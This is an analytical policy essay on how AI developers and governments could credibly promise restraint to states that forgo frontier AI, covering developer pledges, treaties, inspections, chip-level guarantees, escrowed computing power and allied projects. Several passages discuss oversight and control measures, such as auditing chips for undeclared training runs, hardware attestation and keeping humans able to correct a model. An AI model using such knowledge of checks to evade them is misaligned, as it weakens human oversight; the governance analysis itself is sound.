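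flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a critical blog post, complains that the promise does not cover American warrants for data. That is true of the promise about suspension, though Microsoft separately undertook to challenge demands for European public-sector and business customers' data where it had a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it disclosed data in breach of EU law. It can't rule out losing. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement.

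Microsoft can keep its promise to sue whether or not it wins, because filing the suit is its own decision. If Anthropic had made the same promise before the June 2026 export order, it would have had to challenge the order, but it could still have switched the models off that night. Microsoft's backup in Switzerland would be harder to imitate. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to leave the weights with a foreign partner. The US government could forbid that transfer, and a forgoing state that received the weights would have the capability it had agreed not to build.

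### The argument for asking developers

There is still a case for direct assurances, and it has three premises. The first is that the developer controls the capability that the forgoing state fears. This is largely true of the best American models, although a developer does not control a copy of its model that the Pentagon already has. Segal warns that such developers could also cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A government's promise not to coerce the forgoing state would not obviously cover such pressure.

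The next premise is that a promise should come from whoever controls the thing promised, because otherwise the forgoing state gets a promise from someone who can't keep it. This is sensible, but when a government and a developer can each use a model, each can make promises only about its own conduct. The premise therefore supports adding a developer's promise to the government's, but not accepting one in place of the other.

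The last premise, that a developer can bind itself, is the weakest. A contract with large damages can make it unprofitable for a developer to go through with an ordinary sale that the contract forbids, but it can't remove the developer's duty to obey its own government. Many of the promises developers have actually made could also be withdrawn at any time.

#### Orders from the developer's government

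American law can protect a developer that breaks a foreign contract on government orders. The Defense Production Act shields companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under the Act. If the US government compelled a developer to supply a tool that the developer had promised the forgoing state never to supply, an American court would probably award that state nothing. An arbitrator abroad might award damages, but American courts could refuse to enforce the award on public policy grounds.

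Contract law also often excuses a company from performing when a new law or order makes performance illegal. The parties could instead agree that the developer must pay compensation even if the US government cuts off the forgoing state's access. The payment wouldn't restore the service, but it would help cover the cost of replacing it and give the developer a financial reason to lobby against such orders.

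#### Developers' record of changing pledges

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and dropped both promises in February 2025. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In 2017 Altman explained OpenAI's non-profit status by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", but OpenAI created a for-profit arm two years later.

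Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 matters most here because it concerned restraint in building dangerous systems. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version removed that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure clearly, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

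These may be good reasons for changing a safety policy. Anthropic announced the change openly, and a company that kept a promise it believed had become harmful would deserve little praise. But a forgoing state needs a promise that the developer will keep even if it later sees reasons like these to change it. The commitment to pause lapsed when competition made it hard to keep, before Anthropic had ever been required to act on it, and no outsider had the right to object.

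In its place, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a published plan for improving its safeguards. It has since published risk reports, including the August report that METR reviewed. Publishing a report is much easier than pausing, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would keep a harder promise.

A contract would have required the other party's consent to such a change. It would normally also remain binding after a change of leader, which can happen quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. But a rival that bought only a developer's weights and hired its researchers would not automatically take on the developer's contracts, so the assurance would need to forbid the developer from transferring its weights to anyone who had not accepted the same terms.

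#### Private diplomacy

The people who would make these promises are not elected. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI that rejected the idea that technical power brings a right to govern, according to Fried. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at its presentation that developers could not set the ethical limits of their systems alone, because commercial incentives shape the technology. In an earlier essay, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever similarly wrote that the public should democratically decide the limits on powerful AI, according to The Decoder.

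The objection is weak against some promises. A company can turn down a customer without democratic approval, and a promise never to sell attack tools is an ordinary business decision, if an unusually firm one. But a developer that offers a foreign government access if that government abandons its AI programme is negotiating a matter of national policy. Elected officials might have wanted different terms, or preferred that an ally build its own systems. The developer would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be asking a potential competitor to leave the market.

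Some developers have also openly taken sides between states. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges the US and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier AI, and argues that a lead would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states. The company says it hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. Even so, Beijing would have little reason to treat an Anthropic promise as independent of American policy, though a small democracy might find the same promise much easier to believe.

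#### The Logan Act

An American developer would also have to consider the Logan Act, which makes it a crime for an American citizen, without the US government's authority, to deal with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Congress passed the act in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia Quaker, went to Paris on his own initiative to ease tensions between France and the United States.

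Prosecutors have obtained only two known indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. A federal court suggested in 1964 that the Act's wording might be too vague to be constitutional. The Act refers to citizens, so it is unclear whether it applies to companies, though it would apply to their American executives.

A contract to supply a model to Australia's health service would clearly not break the Logan Act. An executive would take more of a risk by promising Beijing restraint in return for a change in Chinese AI policy while Washington was negotiating on the same subject, or by promising to help a foreign state get round an export order. Prosecution seems unlikely given the Act's record, but a government already in a dispute with a developer could use the Act as a threat. Official permission would remove the problem, since the Act covers only unauthorised dealings,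 but the promise would then be less independent of the US government, which the state relying on it fears.

### Capability limits agreed among developers

In late 2026 the two leading American AI start-ups began discussing promises they might make to each other. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. One of his proposed measures of capability is perplexity, which describes how well a model that has completed pretraining, the first stage of training, predicts the next fragment of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

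OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely fragments a model is guessing among at each step, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, a developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

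Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. According to The Rupture Brief, they also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence that a developer will show restraint even when it is a competitive disadvantage, but their essay named no outside body to verify compliance with the limits.

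Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Companies test their models on different code, so their losses can't be compared. Loss also doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still build a much more capable model. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

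Kaplan has the better argument about measurement, which Pachocki partly anticipated by proposing to combine loss with other measures. Anthropic's position on verification is also stronger. In his second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei proposed legislation that would give evaluators the same access as employees and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

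Mutual limits would address Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, since each company would hold back only if the others did. But every promise would then depend on the least reliable participant. If one developer crossed a limit, or was suspected of it, the others would have a reason to abandon theirs. Competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may also violate American antitrust law. The nuclear exporters had lawyers monitor all their discussions to prevent them from exchanging competitively sensitive information. Pachocki's plan, in which each company would adopt the limits individually, might reduce the antitrust risk.

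None of this amounts to a security assurance. No foreign state would be a party or could complain of a breach. The proposed milestone concerns whether people can monitor AI, but a forgoing state also worries about what people will do with it. A model well below the limit could still shut down a power grid on a general's orders. The limits would help such a state only indirectly, by slowing progress at the frontier. This would delay the moment when the gain from breaking a promise becomes enormous and give the state more time to obtain better protection.

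### Promises a developer can keep alone

A developer should promise only things that remain within its power after its government has objected. Few promises meet that standard completely.

| Promise | Can the developer keep it alone? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| To challenge harmful orders in court | Yes | It may lose, or win too late |
| Not to sell attack tools or give access to named clients | Mostly | A government order to supply, or a secret sale by an employee |
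| To disclose incidents and dangerous capabilities | Mostly | Secrecy rules, or its own redactions |
| To prevent theft of the weights | No, it can promise only its best efforts | A skilled thief or a disloyal employee |
| To keep supplying a model | No | An export order |
| That its government will not use AI against the forgoing state | No | Copies in government hands, or another supplier |

A promise not to sell is the most useful of these assurances to a state that fears its neighbours. It should cover resellers and subsidiaries, and it would be worthless if the developer published its models' weights.

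Disclosure demands less of the developer and would also make other promises easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. A forgoing state could ask for one of those places, or for a say in who fills them.

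A forgoing state should also ask for the right to know what the developer has withheld. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, but METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were. An agreement could go further and let a few of the state's experts read the redacted evidence under a duty of confidentiality.

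A developer could even promise to tell the forgoing state whether it had ever given its own government a copy of its weights. But the government could classify that fact, and the developer could then keep its promise only by breaking the law.

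## Arrangements that bind government and developer together

A government can overrule a developer's promises, and it can't always see whether its developers are keeping the promises the government has made. An arrangement that binds both of them might solve both problems.

An arrangement that binds government and developer together should be judged on whether it restrains the government, the developer or both, and on whether the state that gives something up in return for the assurance can check that it works. The table gives brief answers to these questions for seven options.

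| Arrangement | Does it restrain the government? | Does it restrain the developer? | Can the forgoing state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with licensing and foreign inspections | Only if inspectors can enter military sites | Yes | Partly. Inspectors can find large data centres but not every copy of a model |
| Agreement signed by both states and the developer | Yes, in law | Yes, in law | Only if the agreement adds inspections |
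| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Weakly, because it can retrain its copy | Weakly, because it writes the specification | For public models, but not for government versions |
| Limits built into AI chips | Yes, on chips that have them | Yes, on chips that have them | Largely, once the technology exists |
| Computing power held in a third country | If it would lose more than it gained | If it owns the chips | It can count the chips, but may not detect a breach |
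| Public ownership | No | Yes, by absorbing it | No better than before |
| Partnership among allies | If the allies can block its decisions | Yes | Only if it is a member |

### Licences at home and inspectors from abroad

In the most familiar arrangement, the state giving the assurance signs a treaty accepting responsibility for its developers. It then requires them to hold a licence to train or sell frontier models, and lets foreign inspectors visit them.

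The Chemical Weapons Convention works in roughly this way. Its members must outlaw private weapons-making and open their chemical industries to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. In Britain, companies and universities report to the government on the chemicals the convention covers, and the government passes the information to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for the most tightly controlled chemicals are due at least 90 days before the next year begins. British law also requires a licence for certain very toxic chemicals and makes companies admit OPCW inspectors.

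The OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It also marked its 500th industry inspection in China, so even a great power that guards its secrets can accept regular visits to its companies. In 2015 the OPCW was carrying out 241 inspections a year, and more than 80 of its 191 members had plants that inspectors could visit, according to Diplomat Magazine. If the number of such countries has stayed about the same, 200 inspections a year average two or three per country.

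Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that regulators would need to watch only the five to ten largest developers of frontier AI. Under Belfield's plan, a developer would tell its government before starting a very large training run, and might later need approval. Auditors would check for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with something the developer had not reported, but the auditors would not see what it was computing. Inspectors could then visit the data centre, look for tampering and compare what they found with the developer's reports. An international agency would monitor the national regimes, and countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips.

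The threat of losing chips would work against most countries but not easily against the US, whose companies design the best ones. Allies that make the chips and the machines that produce them would have to join in. The plan also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power.

A more basic problem is that these inspections would detect a secret training run more easily than a forbidden use. A chemical inspector can test a sample for a banned substance, but a model that can repair a power grid's software can probably attack it too, so inspecting the model would not reveal what its owner planned to do. To support an assurance, the licence would also have to cover the developer's customers, and inspectors would need access to the developer's records of who had used the model and for what.

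Inspectors would need similar access to the government's own computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including a military one. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), notes that the OPCW must stay ready to carry one out. No member asked for one in the convention's first 28 years. The inspected state may also protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors could still learn a lot at a chemical plant under those restrictions, but very little in a data centre with its computers logged off.

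The American law that implements the convention goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress attached the same condition to an AI treaty, inspectors could visit Anthropic and OpenAI but might never see the Pentagon's copies of their models.

### One agreement with three signatures

Instead of relying on a treaty between governments and a separate contract with the developer, all three parties could sign the same agreement.

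Nuclear supply agreements offer a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In December 1983 Morocco, the US and the IAEA signed the agency's *Project and Supply Agreement* (1983), under which the US supplied enriched uranium for a Moroccan research reactor. Romania later made a similar agreement, the IAEA's *Fifth Supply Agreement* (2008). The IAEA was the third party to both agreements, and no company signed either.

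A British proposal of 2011 deals more directly with private suppliers. Its model agreement between a supplier state, a recipient state and the IAEA appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier state promises not to interrupt deliveries of reactor fuel under a commercial contract, even if a private company supplies the fuel. It attaches a copy of the export licence to the agreement and promises not to revoke or suspend the licence unless its international obligations or its published licensing standards require it.

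A clause like this would have helped Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. The letter that cut them off is hard to call a published standard, although published regulations grant the power to send such letters.

The model agreement has weaknesses that a forgoing state should not copy. It lasts for up to three years, and the supplier state promises uninterrupted supply only "so far as it is able". The parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method. The IAEA confirms that the recipient is following the rules, but no one is responsible for checking the supplier. The recipient also keeps its right to develop its own fuel industry, so it risks less than a state that gives up frontier AI.

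The Channel Tunnel is a better precedent because the governments and the companies signed the same contract. Britain and France agreed by treaty in February 1986 to let private companies build and run the tunnel. A month later, the two governments and two companies signed the contract reproduced in Getlink's *Extracts of the Concession Agreement* (1986). Between 2000 and 2002, migrants staying at a nearby French hostel repeatedly broke into the terminal. Britain also fined the companies for migrants who got through.

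The companies took both governments to a tribunal set up under the treaty. Getlink's *Illegal immigrants* (2007) explains that the contract obliged the two states to take the measures necessary for the companies to operate the tunnel. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Eurotunnel Arbitration*, the tribunal held both states liable in January 2007 for failing to prevent the break-ins but rejected a separate claim about French subsidies to a ferry company.

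A company can therefore hold its own government to an international agreement before judges the government doesn't control. But the case took more than three years and led to compensation, which would do little to help a country whose power grid was down. The break-ins were also public, whereas a developer might never learn of a secret attack.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is the agreement behind Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company, in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) described it as an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that gives assurances to the American and Emirati governments. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) explains that, despite the name, only the two companies are parties to it, though both governments helped shape it. The companies promised to obey US export law and keep American technology from leaking to others. A joint committee is supposed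 to review compliance every quarter, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London.

That agreement mainly protects the US from its partner. It does not stop Washington from cutting the partner off. Since nobody has published the text, other states can't judge how strong it is. It also seems to cover only the systems Microsoft runs in G42's data centres. Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE, a much larger campus that G42 is building for OpenAI and other American companies.

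An agreement for a forgoing state could combine the better parts of these precedents. The promising state would agree not to use AI against the forgoing state or order the developer to help it do so. The developer would agree not to sell the means of attack. Any of the three parties could take a dispute to a tribunal named in a published text. The promising state would breach the agreement if it ordered the developer to break its word. Its government's signature would also remove any risk under the Logan Act.

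An agreement signed by today's developers would not bind a company founded next year. The promising state could close this gap by making signing a condition of every frontier AI licence.

### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

Model specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution, describe how a developer intends its model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other states' sovereignty, which the US has already promised in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model trained successfully on this principle would refuse to help black out the forgoing state, whether a general or a criminal asked.

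They think the principle would have some value even if officials could easily bypass it, because doing so would mean breaking another public promise. The government could make this harder by requiring a public procedure for any change to the specification. It could also order an audit whenever an agency removed the principle from its own copy, and limit the number of people with access to the altered model.

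Retraining is the most obvious weakness, as it is for any trained refusal. The government may not need to retrain the model if it has a separate version from the start, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. A forgoing state could test the public model by asking it for forbidden help, but it could not test a version on a classified network. The state would have most reason to fear that version, and the specification it had read might not apply to it.

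The question of whether a model will respect sovereignty also arises again with each new model. Patell and Guest consider training a model to help build its successor only if the successor will respect sovereignty too. Nobody knows how to make such a rule survive many generations of models. Doing so would also be dangerous, because a developer must be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make malicious principles permanent.

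Even a model that always obeyed its specification might contribute to an attack indirectly. It could refuse to plan a strike but help engineers invent a better sensor or a lighter drone, which the armed forces could then use without any AI model. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also block much ordinary research.

I would treat a sovereignty clause as an easy addition to an assurance. It might stop a careless official or a customer with stolen login details, but a government that had decided to attack could remove it.

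### Limits built into the chips

Hardware could provide some of the evidence that a specification can't. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* is a proposed device that combines an AI chip with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules. In a military data centre, for example, it might prove that the chip was running an approved, unaltered model without revealing what officers had asked the model.

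Belfield describes a related idea in which chips begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. A forgoing state that held one of the keys could veto new models, but not models that already existed. Chips also could not easily distinguish defensive work from an attack.

Everyone would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a rival would have similar suspicions about an American-designed chip. They suggest that states could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. This might raise the cost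 of the security features from 5% to 10% of the total, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

Under the plan, states would also have to monitor the chip factories, using cameras, resident observers from each bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one chip in 1,000. If someone slips n altered chips into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

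| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a state that wanted to fill a secret data centre with altered chips, but not against theft, because one compromised device might be enough to extract a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie would add other protections, such as assigning finished chips to customers at random, so that a cheater could not be sure of receiving the altered ones.

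Older chips without the device would remain in use for years, so states would have to register any large stocks of them. The device is also not ready, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development. An assurance given today can't rely on it, but could commit both sides to adopt it once it works.

### Computing power that a third country could seize

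A state that makes a promise could also put something valuable in escrow and agree to forfeit it if it breaks the promise. Patell and Guest raise three difficulties with this.

The first question is when the US should get its assets back. If it recovered them on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Computing power is attractive because the chips could stay in another country indefinitely while Americans used them over the internet. If the US broke the agreement, the host country could seize or destroy them.

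Deciding how much to deposit is also hard. In the earlier example, a state would gain 200 from coercing its neighbour and lose 30 in trade and goodwill, so chips worth more than 170 would deter it. If better AI raised the gain to 2,000, the chips would have to be worth more than 1,970, and the original chips would lose value as newer ones appeared. The deposit could grow over time, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention. The original Declaration of Independence would presumably keep its value, but a US president would be unlikely to agree to send it abroad.

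Finally, a state with a decisive advantage might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the forgoing state, so the attacker would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder, but the host must also be willing to anger a superpower at its strongest. The host's threat to seize the chips therefore has the same power-shift problem as the promise it is meant to support.

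Because the chips are privately owned, the developer would lose them whether it or the government broke the assurance. This would directly deter the developer, but after a breach by the government, the host would be punishing a company that might have opposed the attack. The government could take on more of the loss by promising in advance to compensate the company. Either way, developers with a lot of equipment abroad would have a strong reason to lobby against a breach.

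American companies already plan to put many chips where a foreign government could seize them. Chavez describes a preliminary agreement that might let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 400,000 of them for data centres run by American firms. Negotiations were continuing in October 2025. Nobody has agreed that the UAE should seize the chips if Washington breaks a promise to someone else, and as a close American partner, it might well refuse.

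### Public ownership and partial control

A government could take over the developer to try to avoid the problem of the two making separate promises. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) places nationalisation at the far end of a range of government control. A government might begin by demanding information about models, then require permission for some releases, and later bring developers into classified work. The article argues that "soft nationalization" has already begun in the US but that a full takeover is likely only after a crisis, partly because of the legal disputes over compensation and intellectual property. It also predicts that China will keep steering its developers rather than take them over, since a takeover could drive away the researchers who make them useful.

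Full public ownership would simplify some things for a state that has promised restraint. If the developer became a government agency, everything it did in that role would count as an act of the state. The government could no longer blame a disobedient company, although employees could still be disloyal and models could still behave in unintended ways.

The drawback is that no outside company could refuse to take part in an attack. The forgoing state would depend on Congress, the courts and the consciences of officials. Patell and Guest show how weak congressional oversight can be. A president who orders a covert operation must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can tell only eight congressional leaders and keep the information from the full committees indefinitely.

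A failed 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. That definition would not have covered an AI system that could black out a country in minutes without any soldiers taking part. If the US nationalised its AI developers, closing gaps like these would matter more, because there would be fewer other checks.

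Partial government control of a developer could be worse for a forgoing state than full control or none. President Trump has shown interest in taking public stakes in leading AI developers, and the US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give a developer another reason to please the government. But officials could influence the developer and still disown its actions, because shares alone would not make the government legally responsible for the company.

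### A partnership among allies

Belfield prefers a public-private partnership in which the US, its democratic allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and partner countries receive technology and early deliveries according to how much they contribute. That programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

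Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely American national project, with 1 as the best score.

| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
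| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and Belfield says specialists have reached no consensus. But Belfield ranks the national project last on provoking a race, provoking conflict and misuse, the risks that would most worry a forgoing state. Other countries would have good reason to fear a model that belonged entirely to a rival's government.

The partnership's top scores on the same qualities are less convincing to a state outside it. China would face the US together with the countries that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar coalition of allied governments and private companies, specifically to defend against hostile uses of AI. China would probably not find such a coalition reassuring.

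For a friendly state, though, membership could be better than an assurance. It would give up its own programme in return for a share in a joint one, rather than for a promise. It would see what the project was building and might have a vote on how the members used it. Belfield argues that allies could insist on such terms, because the US needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

### One developer or several

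Having fewer developers makes it less likely that one will break the government's promise, but it can also make it less likely that one will refuse to help the government break it.

The second effect is that having fewer companies would probably make each one less likely to refuse. A government that depended on one company would have much more reason to threaten it, buy it or take it over, and once the government owned it, no independent company would be left to refuse. If each company's chance of refusing stayed the same, having fewer of them would instead make a refusal harder to get round, because the government would have fewer alternatives.

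The figures used earlier can show how these effects combine. Each developer has a 95% chance of keeping the government's promise and an 80% chance of refusing to help with an attack. The government has a 15% chance of attempting one. The forgoing state loses 30 if a developer breaks the promise and 100 if the government's attack succeeds, and it would lose 10 by continuing to build its own AI. In the allied project, any one of three allies can block an attack, and each has a 30% chance of doing so.

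| Who builds the models | Chance that a developer breaks the promise | Chance that a government attack goes ahead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent companies | 19% | 9% | 14 |
| One independent company | 5% | 3% | 4.5 |
| One company under pressure, with a 30% chance of refusing | 5% | 10.5% | 12 |
| One state-owned developer | 0% | 15% | 15 |
| One allied project | 5% | 5% | 7 |

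With these numbers, the forgoing state should stop building only if it faces one truly independent company or the allied project. State ownership removes the possibility that a company will disobey, but leaves the state slightly worse off than it would be with four private developers. A single company is the best case only while it can resist pressure. If its chance of refusing fell below about 43%, the forgoing state should keep building.

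The allied project does well because each ally can veto an attack, so adding allies makes an attack less likely. Adding competing suppliers, by contrast, makes a refusal by any one of them less effective.

This depends on the allies controlling every usable copy of the model, perhaps through the cryptographic keys that Belfield describes, and on their caring what happens to the state that forgoes its own programme. If that state were a rival of the whole alliance, each ally might have only a 10% chance of blocking an attack. The expected loss would then rise to about 12, and the state would do better to keep its own programme.
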